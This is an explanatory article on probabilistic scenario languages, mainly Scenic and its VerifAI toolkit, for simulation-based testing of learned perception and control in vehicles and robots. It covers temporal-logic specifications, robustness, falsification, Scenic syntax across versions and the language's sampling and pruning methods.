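# Probabilistic scenario languages for testing learned perception and control

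## Learned controllers, simulators and scenarios

A probabilistic scenario language is a programming language for describing situations in which to test a machine. One program describes many situations, some more likely than others. For example, it might describe a badly parked car at a range of distances and angles, in any colour and any weather. A simulator then runs situations sampled from the program, computing how vehicles move and rendering what an on-board camera would record. Engineers use such languages mostly to test cars, aircraft and robots that depend on neural networks. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scenic* that the alternative, gathering more data from real roads, is slow and expensive, and that rare and dangerous cases such as car accidents may be impossible to collect. Their language, Scenic, is the best documented of its kind. Its companion toolkit, VerifAI,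 searches the situations a Scenic program describes for ones in which the machine fails.

### The closed loop

*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) studies an automatic emergency brake. A neural network trained on labelled examples classifies each picture from the car's camera as showing an obstacle or not. A controller, which is ordinary code, combines that answer with the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle, and sets the brake. The next picture shows how the car and the surrounding traffic have moved. Engineers call this a closed loop, because each output affects the inputs that follow.

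In a closed loop, the harm done by a wrong network output depends on the rest of the system and its environment. A single missed frame may only delay braking by a few hundredths of a second, but a badly timed error can do much more harm. Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describes a simulated car that has to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. Its controller starts to change lanes once the estimated distance falls below 15 metres. In one failing run, the network estimated 14.5 metres when the true distance was 30, so the condition for changing lanes was met at about twice the intended distance.

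Testing such a system requires a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Nobody knows how to write one for the network alone. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, so there are 256^(1000×600×3) possible images, a number more than four million digits long. A specification of "sees cars correctly" would have to determine whether each of these images shows a car. People can tell by looking, but they cannot write down the rule they use, which is a large part of why engineers train a network to do it. A set of labelled photographs is not a specification either, because it only gives examples of correct answers without defining what makes an answer correct.

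"Stays 5 m from other cars" is easier to specify because it mentions only positions, which a simulator records exactly. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) therefore proposes specifying the end-to-end behaviour of the system that contains the network, without fully specifying the network itself. A misclassification then matters if it leads the vehicle to break a rule. However, someone still has to work out afterwards whether the network, the controller or something else caused the violation.

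### Always, eventually and robustness

Specifications of this kind usually take the form of temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Signal temporal logic, a common choice for vehicles and robots, starts from inequalities between measured quantities and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators for time. "Always" (written □ or G) requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval, and "eventually" (◇ or F) requires it to hold at some moment. The emergency brake of Dreossi and colleagues has the specification

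G_[0,T] (‖x_ego − x_obs‖ ≥ 2),

which means that from the start of the run to time T the distance between the car and the obstacle is always at least 2 metres. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example with the other operator: ◇_[0,100] (d_goal < 10), or in words, at some point in the next 100 seconds the vehicle comes within 10 feet of its goal. VerifAI uses metric temporal logic, a close relative.

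A formula like this is true or false of a given run. For testing, a number is more useful, because a near miss and a run in which nothing came close are both "true" and yet very different as clues. Robustness, written ρ, supplies the number. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, worked out an early version. Suppose the distance to another car must always stay above 5 m, and in one run it measures 9, then 6, then 4.2 m. The margins are 9 − 5 = 4, 6 − 5 = 1 and 4.2 − 5 = −0.8. "Always" is only as good as its worst moment, so

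ρ = min(4, 1, −0.8) = −0.8.

The minus sign means that the run violated the specification, and the magnitude shows by how much, here 80 centimetres. If the last distance had been 5.3 m, ρ would have been 0.3, and the run would have barely satisfied the specification. A value of exactly zero is inconclusive, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes. For "eventually", ρ is the maximum margin instead of the minimum, since the condition only has to hold once. If a vehicle must eventually get within 10 feet of its goal and its measured distances are 40, 12 and 7 feet, the margins are −30, −2 and 3, so ρ = 3.

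This is robustness in space. Temporal robustness measures how much delay a run could tolerate. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) presents the two together.

The number ρ has weaknesses as a guide. Corso and colleagues also give the example of a rule that two planes must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Either separation is enough for safety, so the margin at each moment is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100). If two planes are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 20 feet apart vertically, the margin is the larger of 2,500 and −80, so it is 2,500 and doesn't reflect the dangerously small vertical gap. Quantities with large numerical values can hide the others in this way. Rescaling helps, but it requires knowing the range of each quantity beforehand.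 A minimum over time also depends on a single instant of the run, and when the worst instant jumps from one time to another, ρ changes with a kink. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives these nested minima and maxima, together with the complexity of the simulated system, as the reason why people mostly search with methods that need no derivatives.

### Scenes, scenarios and falsification

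A scene is one configuration of objects and all their properties, such as position, heading and colour, plus global conditions such as the weather. The ego is the vehicle or agent under test. The scene is defined from the ego's viewpoint, so rendered images show what its camera would record. An abstract scenario is a probability distribution over situations, written as a program. A concrete scenario is one sample from that distribution, specific enough to simulate. It fixes the starting conditions, but where the ego ends up depends on its own software during the simulation.

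The car industry uses some of these words differently. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel and colleagues, 2018) proposed three levels: functional scenarios in plain language, logical scenarios with a range and optionally a probability distribution for each parameter, and concrete scenarios with a fixed value for each parameter. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) uses "abstract scenario" only for a set of temporal-logic constraints, which need not include probabilities. It lists Scenic among the languages for abstract scenarios because Scenic's users state constraints, but Scenic also has distributions over parameters, which Menzel and colleagues allowed in logical scenarios.

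Falsification is a search for inputs that make a system violate its specification. In Corso and colleagues' notation, **x** is everything the tester can vary, f(**x**) is the resulting run, and ψ is the set of runs that satisfy the specification. The task is to find an **x** for which f(**x**) ∉ ψ. Such an **x**, or the run it produces, is a counterexample, and it shows that the system can fail in simulation. Robustness turns the search into a minimisation, in which the tester tries values of **x**, computes ρ for each run, and looks for values that push ρ below zero. The search requires no knowledge of the internals of the network or the simulator, so it still works for networks too large for mathematical proof. But without that knowledge, even a thousand runs without a counterexample do not rule out a failure in the next one. Corso and colleagues distinguish two further tasks, finding the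 most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure, both of which require a model of how often each situation occurs.

### Pixels and semantic features

The tester still has to choose what to vary. Much of the research on fooling neural networks varies pixels. In the fast gradient sign method, which Dreossi and colleagues survey along with several others, the attacker works out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error L, and then moves every value a small step ε in that direction:

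x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x)).

The result is an adversarial example. A person may see no difference between the two pictures, but the network labels them differently. This is important to an engineer worried about an attacker, but less clearly so to one worried about ordinary traffic, because rain or a different parking spot would hardly ever produce that exact pattern of tiny changes. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) similarly argues that perturbations chosen without regard to context are somewhat ad hoc and may not correspond to realistic inputs.

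Dreossi, Jha and Seshia vary the scene that an image shows. In one experiment, they described each image by three quantities: how far ahead another car is, how far to the side it is, and how bright the image is. A space of meaningful parameters like these is a semantic feature space (VerifAI's papers also call it the abstract feature space). They sampled this space evenly, generated an image for each point, and gave the images to Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier. Some of the misclassifications were harmless, such as one involving a car too far away to be a hazard. Another misclassified image showed a nearby car slightly on the wrong side of the road, where a mistake could lead to a violation of the safe distance.

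Analysing the braking system twice without the real network separates the harmless errors from the dangerous ones. The first analysis assumes a classifier that is always right, and the second assumes one that is always wrong. If the car stays safe in the second analysis, the network's errors in that situation are harmless. If it crashes in the first, better perception would not have prevented the crash. The search through images only needs to cover the remaining situations, where the car is safe with the first classifier but unsafe with the second.

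Semantic features are useful partly because they make the search space small. Ten steps along each of three axes give 1,000 images, which a computer can handle easily, whereas the pixel version of the problem has 1.8 million axes. The failures are also situations that can occur, such as a car on the wrong side of the road, although they still need checking outside the simulator because a rendered image may differ from a photograph in ways that affect a network. A person can also understand the failures. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) searched over variations of the scene with the broken-down vehicle and the cones, and found a crash in which the network failed to detect the cones because the vehicle behind them was orange.

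The same crash shows that this kind of search cannot find failures that depend on features nobody parametrised. The search could find the crash because the experimenters had chosen to vary the colour of the broken-down vehicle, along with positions, orientations, and the ego's cruising speed and reaction time. If they had left out colour, the search would never have tried orange unless the vehicle happened to be orange from the start. Seshia and colleagues themselves write that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to define all the variables. Adding more features soon brings back the original problem of too many combinations, since ten features with ten values each already make ten billion.

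Dreossi, Jha and Seshia answer that they mean to prioritise semantic changes, not to ignore arbitrary ones, which remain worth considering where security is the concern. This seems right to me as a policy for finding bugs, since a crash found this way still counts even if the list of semantic features is incomplete. But it gives little support for concluding that a system is safe, because a search that finds no crashes has covered only the listed features.

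Retraining a network on the failures that testing finds does not always fix them either. The same three researchers trained a small network to recognise a cow on the road, to 95% accuracy, and connected it to an emergency brake in a driving simulator. After they retrained the network with images it had got wrong, the car braked earlier and hit the obstacle at a lower speed, but it still hit it in the bad configurations. They call their results preliminary.

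### Twelve cars at random

Once the features are fixed, drawing each one's value uniformly at random fails to produce realistic scenes, as Fremont and colleagues explain with the example of twelve cars on a road. Most of the resulting scenes have cars facing sideways or backward, and some have cars that overlap, which is physically impossible. If every heading is equally likely, a car points within 10 degrees of its lane's direction one time in 18. The chance that all twelve do is roughly 1 in 18¹², or one in a quadrillion, even before checking whether the cars are on the road or overlap. A network's errors on such scenes are poor evidence of how it would do in traffic.

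Placing all twelve cars by hand gives a sensible scene, but only one. A tester wants many scenes in which the cars are in lanes, face roughly the right way and do not overlap, but otherwise vary freely. A probabilistic programming language lets a program draw values at random and state conditions that those values must meet. The program defines a probability distribution, which is the distribution of the random draws restricted to the cases in which the conditions hold.

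Scenic applies this to physical space, with syntax for positions, headings and behaviour over time. Its programs can be as specific or as general as the test requires. Fremont and colleagues give examples ranging from "a car at 1.2 m × 4 m" through "a car near 1.2 m × 4 m" and "a badly-parked car" to "a car on the road". An engineer can start with a general scenario and add conditions, or start with a known failure and loosen its conditions step by step to find out which details mattered.

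## How a Scenic program describes a scene and its agents

The shortest useful Scenic program has three lines. Fremont and colleagues write it as follows in the syntax of Scenic 2, the version in their journal article:

```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model
ego = Car
Car
```

The first line loads a world model, a library of everything specific to one simulator. Here the simulator is the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and the library contains a map of its roads and a class called `Car`. Scenic itself has only general geometry built in. The second line creates a car and makes it the ego, and the third creates another car for the ego's camera to capture.

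The program gives neither car a position, so both take the defaults in the class definition, which begins:

```
class Car:
    position: Point on road
    heading: roadDirection at self.position
```

`road` is a region, Scenic's term for a set of points, and `Point on road` means a uniformly random point in that set. `roadDirection` is a vector field that assigns the direction of traffic to every point. Each car therefore appears at a random point on the road and faces the direction of traffic there. Scenic picks the car's model uniformly at random from 13 vehicles in the game and its colour according to statistics on real cars. Ten more `Car` lines would give a scene of twelve cars, all on the road and aligned with traffic.

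Scenic never generates a scene in which the two cars overlap, even though the program contains no explicit rule to keep them apart. In Scenic 2, every object must by default lie inside the workspace, not intersect another object and be visible from the ego. These built-in requirements also change the distribution of scenes. Suppose that 100 m of road is visible from half of the possible ego positions and only 50 m from the other half. The second car is twice as likely to be visible when the ego is in the first half, so about two thirds of the generated scenes have the ego there, even though Scenic draws the ego's position uniformly by default.

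### From a parked car to a hidden one

A tester usually wants more control over where the second car goes. `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` puts it 20 to 40 m ahead of the ego and up to 10 m to either side, with each number drawn uniformly from its range. The car still faces in the road direction. Adding `facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection` lets it deviate from that direction by up to 5 degrees. Without `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure the angle from north instead of from the direction of traffic at the car's own position.

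Parked cars need a reference point on the curb. The line

`spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb`

picks a uniformly random point on the part of the curb that the ego can see. An `OrientedPoint` has a direction as well as a position, and this one points along the road. `Car left of spot by 0.25` then parks a car a quarter of a metre from the curb, whichever way the street runs. For a badly parked car, Fremont and colleagues increase the gap to half a metre and turn the car by

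`badAngle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg`

`Uniform` picks one value from a list, so the car is angled 10 to 20 degrees from straight, to either side with equal probability.

A harder case for a car detector is one car partly hiding another, and Fremont and colleagues wrote a short program that generates such scenes. It begins with a random angle:

`wiggle = Range(-10 deg, 10 deg)`

The next line, `ego = Car with roadDeviation wiggle`, creates the ego and turns it away from the road direction by that angle. Then comes the car in front:

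`c = Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)`

The word `visible` puts the centre of this car at a random point within the ego's view, and `resample` draws a new angle for it. Without `resample`, both cars would deviate by the same angle, because a name in Scenic stands for a single draw. After `x = Range(0, 1)`, for instance, the two coordinates of `(x, x)` are always equal.

The program then chooses a sideways shift of 1.25 to 2.75 m, to the left or the right:

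`leftRight = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(1.25, 2.75)`

The last statement creates the partly hidden car:

`Car beyond c by (leftRight, Range(4, 10)), with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)`

`beyond` measures along the line of sight from the ego to `c`, so the new car is 4 to 10 m behind `c` from the camera's viewpoint, and the sideways shift leaves part of it visible. This works wherever `c` is. With ordinary coordinates, the programmer would have to calculate the direction of the line of sight and rotate both offsets to match.

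The syntax depends on the version. Fremont and colleagues first described Scenic in a Berkeley technical report in April 2018, and the version in their 2019 conference paper still generates only static scenes. Version 2 added movement over time. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3, which added the third dimension.

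| Purpose | 2019 paper | Scenic 2 | Scenic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the game's library | `import gtaLib` | `model scenic.simulators.gta.model` | as in Scenic 2 |
| Create a car | `Car` | `Car` | `new Car` |
| Uniform range | `(20, 40)` | `Range(20, 40)` | `Range(20, 40)` |
| Position as a vector | `0 @ 30` | `(0, 30)` | `(0, 30)` or `(0, 30, 0)` |
| Agents that act over time | none | behaviours and monitors | as in Scenic 2, but monitors need `require monitor` |

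Some of the changes affect what a program means. According to Scenic's version history, objects in Scenic 3 no longer have to be visible from the ego unless their class requires it. The game's `Car` class requires this, so the three-line program still places the second car in the ego's view. If the class didn't require visibility, the second car could be on the other side of the map.

### How Scenic builds an object

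Phrases such as `left of spot by 0.5` are called specifiers. Each one is a function. It takes the values of some properties of the new object, called its dependencies, and returns values for other properties. The class defaults work the same way. Take a badly parked bus, which one could write as `Car left of spot by 0.5, with model BUS, facing badAngle relative to roadDirection`:

| Specifier | Depends on | Sets |
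|---|---|---|
| `with model BUS` | nothing | model |
| class default for width | model | width |
| `left of spot by 0.5` | width | position, and optionally heading |
| `facing badAngle relative to roadDirection` | position | heading |

The position depends on the width because "0.5 m left of the curb" describes the gap between the curb and the vehicle's right side, while Scenic stores the position of its centre. For a car 1.8 m wide, the centre has to be 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 m from the curb. For a bus 2.5 m wide, it has to be 1.75 m away. In most programming languages the programmer would choose the model first, look up its width, calculate the position and then create the vehicle. In Scenic the specifiers can come in any order, and a fixed procedure sorts them out:

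1. Scenic checks for ambiguity. If two specifiers set the same property and neither does so optionally, it reports an error. Adding `at (120, 300)` to the bus would fail here, because `left of` already sets the position.
2. It collects all the properties the object will have, both those that the specifiers set and those that the class defines.
3. It chooses one source for each property. A specifier that sets the property outright comes before one that sets it optionally, and the class default comes last. The bus gets its heading from `facing` and its width from the class.
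4. It draws up a dependency graph, which for the bus runs from model to width to position to heading. If the graph contains a loop, Scenic reports an error.
5. It evaluates the specifiers in topological order, meaning that it computes each value only after everything that value depends on.

In `Car left of (10, 20), facing toward (0, 0)`, the car's position and heading depend on each other in a loop. The point (10, 20) has no direction of its own, so "left of" it depends on the car's heading, while `facing toward (0, 0)` makes the heading depend on the car's position.

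`left of` uses the object's width but not its heading, so the half-metre gap is exact only for a car parallel to the curb. If the 1.8 m wide car is 4.5 m long and Scenic turns it by 20 degrees, one corner reaches about 1.6 m from its centre towards the curb, 20 cm past the curb line. Scenic rejects that scene if the workspace ends at the curb and otherwise keeps it.

Scenic 3 replaces "optionally" with numbered priorities. According to Scenic's *Specifiers Reference*, priority 1 is the highest, and two specifiers conflict only if they set the same property at the same priority. `ahead of taxi by 100` gives the new object the taxi's orientation with priority 3, while `on road` gives it the road's orientation with priority 2. An object with both specifiers is therefore placed 100 m ahead of the taxi and lines up with the road at that point.

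Both of those specifiers also set the position with priority 1, which would normally be an error. Scenic 3 makes an exception for `on`, which can modify a position that another specifier has already set. Vin and colleagues illustrate the need for this with two cars on an uneven mountain road, one 10 m ahead of the other. `ahead of` alone would put the front car inside the slope, and `on` alone would put it at a random place on the surface. Together, they compute a point 10 m ahead and then project it onto the road.

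The priorities change how some older programs behave. In Scenic 2, a car placed with `offset by` kept its class's default heading, the road direction. In Scenic 3, `offset by` also sets the car's orientation to match the ego's, with priority 3, and any specifier overrides a class default. On a bend, a car 40 m ahead should therefore face the same way as the ego instead of along the road, unless the program also includes `facing roadDirection`.

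### Conditions, weather and noise

A `require` statement lets the programmer add a condition to the built-in ones. In one example, Fremont and colleagues place a car 20 to 40 m ahead of the ego, give it a 30-degree field of view and add `require carB can see ego`. The car then comes roughly towards the ego while still following the direction of its lane. Without `require`, the programmer would have to find every place on the map where oncoming traffic is possible at that distance, leaving out one-way streets. A soft requirement, such as `require[0.5]`, only has to hold with at least the probability in brackets.

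In an example from the Scenic tutorial, a Mars rover has to cross a field of rocks to reach a goal. The program picks a point for a bottleneck, and a requirement keeps this point within 10 degrees of the direction from the rover to the goal. The program puts a large rock there, with a pipe on either side and a gap between the pipes 1.2 times the width of the rover. The rover can climb over rocks but not pipes, so its path planner has to consider climbing.

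The `param` statement assigns fixed or random values to global parameters, such as weather and time of day, which don't belong to any one object. Scenic passes these parameters to the simulator without interpreting them. The library for Grand Theft Auto V uses `time` and `weather`, and the game has 14 kinds of weather.

An engineer who has found a failure can write the scene as a program with fixed numbers, such as a taxi at (120, 300) facing 37 degrees, and then add the line `mutate taxi`. This adds Gaussian noise to the taxi's position and heading, with standard deviations of 1 m and 5 degrees unless the class specifies otherwise. `mutate taxi by 2` doubles the noise. All requirements still apply, so the noise cannot push the taxi into another car. If the failure persists across the variations, it does not depend on the taxi's exact position. Mutation does not change the rest of the scene,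 so testing whether the colour or the background matters takes a few more edits.

In Scenic 2 and 3, `if` and `while` conditions outside behaviours cannot depend on random values, which lets Scenic analyse the program before it draws any samples. The tutorial's workaround is to filter a list and pick at random from what remains, for example from the roads that have exactly two lanes.

### Agents that act

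The programs so far fix the positions of objects at one moment. To make an object move, the programmer gives it a behaviour, which is a function that runs alongside the simulation and issues actions such as setting the throttle or switching on the headlights. Time advances in steps. The statement `take` issues actions for the current step, `wait` lets the step pass without any, and `do` hands over to another behaviour. A car that stands still until the ego comes within 15 m and then drives off along its lane needs only four lines:

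```
behavior WaitUntilClose():
    while (distance from self to ego) > 15:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
```

`FollowLaneBehavior` comes from Scenic's driving library. The `while` here depends on where the ego is, which the restriction on control flow would forbid elsewhere. Behaviours can also draw random numbers as they run. In another example from Fremont and colleagues, a car brakes when a pedestrian is closer than a random threshold between 4 and 7 m. Scenic draws the threshold once, when the behaviour starts, but draws a new braking strength, close to 0.8, at each step when the car brakes.

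Traffic is full of exceptions to normal driving, and Scenic handles them with interrupts:

```
try:
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Object) < 5:
    take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

Scenic checks the condition at the start of every step. If something is within 5 m, it suspends lane following and brakes fully for that step. Once the way is clear, lane following resumes where it stopped. When there are several interrupts, those listed later take precedence. For example, a car might follow its lane, start to pass when an obstacle is less than 20 m ahead, and switch to collision avoidance when the time to collision falls below 5 seconds. If this last switch happens while the car is passing, it avoids the collision, finishes passing, and then returns to following the lane.

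Resuming a behaviour can go wrong if the car has swerved off the road in the meantime. A behaviour can therefore declare a precondition, which must hold when it starts, and invariants, which must hold while it runs. If any of these conditions fails, Scenic discards the simulation unless the program catches the error and handles it, for example by steering the car back onto the road.

Requirements can also apply over time, using `require always` and `require eventually`. For more complicated conditions, Scenic 2 has monitors, functions that observe the simulation without controlling any agent. Fremont and colleagues use one to require that car C stay out of an intersection until cars A and B have both entered it. The monitor records which of A and B have already entered.

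A requirement of this kind determines which runs count as part of the scenario, and testers then evaluate those runs against a specification. If a tester wrote the safety rule "the ego stays 5 m from other cars" as `require always`, Scenic would discard exactly the runs in which the ego broke it.

Whole scenarios can also serve as building blocks. A `scenario` has a `setup` block, which creates objects, and a `compose` block, which runs other scenarios. In Fremont and colleagues' example, the main scenario creates the ego and then runs

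`do ParkedCar(), ParkedCar(0.5)`

which adds two parked cars, one at the default 0.25 m from the curb and the other at 0.5 m. Separate `do` statements run scenarios one after another. `do choose` picks one at random from those whose preconditions hold, so a scenario with a car running a red light can only come up where there is an intersection. `do shuffle` runs all of them in random order. A scenario can also override another's behaviours for a while. If a parked car pulls out in front of a lead car whose normal behaviour doesn't handle this, the new scenario can give the lead car a different behaviour and return the old one when it ends.

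### A scene and a policy

Formally, one sample from a Scenic program is a pair (s₀, π). The scene s₀ gives a value to every property of every object and to every global parameter. The policy π is a function from the history of the simulation so far to the agents' next actions:

a_t = π(s₀, s₁, …, s_t).

Fremont and colleagues call this pair of scene and policy a concrete scenario. The policy can make random choices, so two simulations that begin with the same scene may still turn out differently. A static program generates only a scene.

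At each time step, Scenic sends the actions a_t to the simulator, the simulator computes one step of physics, and Scenic reads back the new state s_{t+1}. Before choosing the next actions, Scenic runs the `compose` blocks and monitors, checks the `require always` conditions, and discards the simulation if any requirement has failed. It also discards a simulation that ends before a `require eventually` condition has come true.

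Scenic describes agents' actions rather than their trajectories and leaves the physics to the simulator. A car, an aircraft and a submarine respond differently to a change of throttle, and simulators already model these differences. Relying on those models keeps the language small and lets one program run in several simulators. Fremont and colleagues ran the same code in two driving simulators, CARLA and LGSVL, using a driving library that refers to lanes and manoeuvres but not to either simulator.

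Scenic treats the simulator's physics as a black box, so it usually cannot determine from the program alone whether a requirement about the future will hold. It has to run the simulation, and if the requirement fails, the computing time is wasted. The same program may also produce different trajectories in different simulators, since the same braking action may stop a car sooner in one than in another.

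### Scenic 3 and the third dimension

Scenic 2 treated the world as flat and every object as a rectangle. *GzScenic* (2021), which links Scenic to the robot simulator Gazebo, mentions the lack of 3D placement as a limitation. A flat world is mostly fine for driving, but Vin and colleagues point out that Scenic 2 could not generate a robot vacuum cleaner underneath a table, because the two rectangles overlap when seen from above and Scenic 2 would treat that as a collision. Scenic 3 gives objects a precise shape, which can come from a standard 3D mesh file, and replaces the single heading angle with yaw, pitch and roll. It also distinguishes `facing toward`, which turns an aircraft horizontally towards a runway, from `facing directly toward`, which also tips its nose down.

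Vin and colleagues wrote a Scenic program for a room with a dining table, four chairs (one of them fallen over), a couch, a coffee table and some toys on the floor, and simulated an iRobot Create vacuuming it. The specification, F_[0,300] (coverage > 1/3), requires the robot to have cleaned more than a third of the room at some point within 300 seconds. They ran 25 simulations each with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 toys. Average robustness clearly fell as the number of toys rose. With 16 toys, 11 of the 25 runs (44%) violated the specification, though with so few runs the true rate for such rooms could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 65%.

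The visibility check also changed. Scenic 2 checked whether the corners of an object's rectangle fell within the viewer's field of view, and ignored anything that might block the view. The program for the partly hidden car worked around this by using offsets that produced the overlap. Scenic 3 traces rays from the viewer to the object and checks whether something blocks them. The user can set how densely the rays are cast, but a small enough visible patch can still fall between two of them.

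This is important when Scenic labels training data. Vin and colleagues generated image sequences in which a car approaches an intersection from behind a row of buildings, with a label on each image for whether the car is visible. Scenic 2 would have labelled the car as visible while it was still behind a building, and in earlier projects people had to remove such images by hand. The new version also let them restrict the data to the hardest cases, with the requirement that the ego cannot see the other car until it is less than 75 m away:

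`require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75`

In Scenic 3, `require` accepts any formula in linear temporal logic, which describes runs that advance in steps. Scenic 2 accepted only "always" and "eventually". With the logic's `until` operator, a rule that cars A and B stay out of an intersection until car C has entered it now takes a single statement instead of a monitor.

The latest version of Scenic on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is 3.1.1, dated 7 May 2026. Scenic 3.1.0 added an interface to the driving simulator MetaDrive and experimental support for reading simulated sensors. Its release notes list versions 0.9.9 to 0.9.16 of CARLA, another driving simulator, as tested. *ScenicRules* (2026), which presents a benchmark for self-driving software, lists MetaDrive and CARLA among the simulators that Scenic works with. Its example program gives ranges for parameters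 such as the ego's target speed and braking force.

Scenic's *Supported Simulators* page also lists Grand Theft Auto V, LGSVL, the robotics simulator Webots and, through VerifAI, the flight simulator X-Plane. Scenic comes with a simple physics simulator, so users can debug a scenario without installing anything else. In *Scenic for ROS*, Torfah, Kim and colleagues (2024) connected Scenic to Gazebo to test indoor robots. They had a Toyota assistance robot fetch a bottle of water along a corridor of randomly placed chairs, and it sometimes failed to avoid the chairs when moving backwards.

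The notes for 3.1.0 also list fixes for two errors that had affected what programs generated. Objects on the shoulder of a road or inside an intersection could face north instead of along their path, and an object's default starting velocity was always zero, even if the program gave it a speed. Comparing new results with older ones therefore requires knowing which version of Scenic produced them.

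## How Scenic draws scenes from a program

A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes, but a simulator needs a single scene with a definite value for every property. A simple way to get one is to run the program from top to bottom, make each random choice as it comes up, and start again whenever a `require` statement fails. Scenic produces the same distribution with less wasted computation.

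### The expression forest

Scenic runs the ordinary part of a program only once, when it compiles the program. During this run it records how the random quantities depend on one another, but draws no random numbers. Fremont and colleagues call the resulting structure an expression forest. Each node is an expression with a random value, and edges connect it to the expressions it depends on. For `Car at x offset by y`, the root is the car's position. Its only child is the expression `x offset by y`, whose children are x and y.

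Scenic draws a scene by working through the program's expression graph from the leaves to the roots. In this example, it draws x and y, combines them, and uses the result to set the car's position. Assigning a name to an expression doesn't create a new node, so every use of that name in a scene refers to the same draw.

Once every node has a value, Scenic checks the built-in requirements and the programmer's own. If any fails, it throws all the values away and draws new ones, including any that come from an external sampler, such as VerifAI's samplers that learn from earlier simulations. This is called rejection sampling. With `x = Range(0, 1)` and `require x > 0.5`, half of the draws fail, and the accepted values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Likewise, if one valid scene was twice as likely as another before the requirements were applied, it still is afterwards.

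### What rejection costs

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first success comes at attempt k is (1 − p)^(k−1) · p, and the average number of attempts is 1/p. Suppose the three-line program with two cars runs in Scenic 2 on a map with 10 km of road, of which 100 m is visible from half of the ego positions and 50 m from the other half. A second car placed at random on the road is visible with probability 75/10,000 = 0.0075, so Scenic needs about 133 attempts per scene on average.

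The programmer could avoid nearly all of these rejections by writing `Car on visible road`, which picks a point only from the road that the ego can see, but this changes the distribution of scenes. In about two thirds of the original program's scenes, the ego is where it can see 100 m. The shortcut lowers that share to about half, because every ego position gets a visible car on the first try.

The worst case is a requirement with probability zero. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, `require x == 0.5` describes a possible value, but in theory the sampler will never draw it and will run forever. In practice, Scenic's `generate` function stops after 2,000 attempts by default, and Scenic reports an error. The error doesn't prove that the scenario is impossible. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the chance that 2,000 in a row fail is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. Neurohr and colleagues criticize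 rejection sampling more generally because it is not guaranteed to find a scene that meets the constraints. Sampling is simpler for logical scenarios, because any draw from the parameter ranges is acceptable.

Fremont and colleagues found that all the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds. Each attempt can take longer in Scenic 3, because checking exact 3D shapes for collisions is slow. According to Vin and colleagues, quick tests that settle the simple cases make sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster. Scenic 3 also checks that the whole object is inside a region. Scenic 2 checked only the corners, so it could accept a scene where a long vehicle cut across the inside of a bend with its middle off the road.

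### Four ways to prune

Scenic can reduce the number of attempts by removing positions that are certain to fail. Fremont and colleagues describe four such pruning methods, which use two operations on regions. Eroding a region by r shrinks it to the points at least r from its edge. Dilating a region by M adds every point within M of it.

| Method | What Scenic must know | Where the object may still go |
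|---|---|---|
| Containment | X is uniform in region R and must fit inside C | R ∩ erode(C, minRadius) |
| Orientation | limits on the relative heading of X and Y, and their maximum distance M | P ∩ dilate(∪Qᵢ, M), where the Qᵢ are the polygons with a suitable heading |
| Size | a minimum width for the group, and M | for a narrow polygon P, P ∩ dilate(∪Qᵢ, M), where the Qᵢ are all the other polygons |
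| Reachability | X must enter R within time T, at speed S or less | dilate(R, S·T) |

For containment, suppose a road is 10 m wide and a car's centre is at least 1 m from every side of the car. If the centre is less than 1 m from the edge of the road, part of the car sticks out whichever way it faces. Scenic can therefore draw the centre from the middle 8 m without losing any valid scene, and the result remains uniform over the valid positions. Scenic must still check that each car fits, because one that is 4.5 m long and turned sideways needs more than 1 m of room.

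For one car this removes only a fifth of the positions, but the effect multiplies with each additional car. If a program places twelve cars independently on that road, all twelve centres land in the strip with probability 0.8¹², or about 7%, so pruning cuts the number of attempts by a factor of about 15. Pruning can also show that a program is impossible before any sampling. In the source code of an early version, Scenic stops with an error if erosion leaves no positions, as it would for a bus 2.5 m wide on a path 2 m wide.

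Orientation pruning relies on a map divided into polygons, each with a single direction of traffic. Suppose a program requires two cars to face in opposite directions and be at most 30 m apart. For each polygon P, Scenic finds the polygons Qᵢ with opposing traffic, dilates them by 30 m, and keeps only the part of P that they now cover. If a 300 m one-way street becomes a two-way road at one end, and there is no other opposing traffic nearby, only about the last 30 m of the street remains. This loses no valid scenes, because the second car has to be in some Qᵢ and the first within 30 m of it. If cars may deviate from the direction of traffic by up to δ, the pseudocode in Fremont and colleagues' 2019 paper widens the allowed range by 2δ, since both cars can deviate.

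Size pruning helps with groups of vehicles. One of Fremont and colleagues' programs generates three lanes of bumper-to-bumper traffic. It places cars 3.5 m to the left and right of the ego, so the group is roughly 7 m wide and cannot fit in a polygon 4 m wide. If one of the cars is in such a polygon, another must be in a different polygon, within a maximum distance M. Scenic can therefore discard every part of the narrow polygon that is more than M from all the other polygons.

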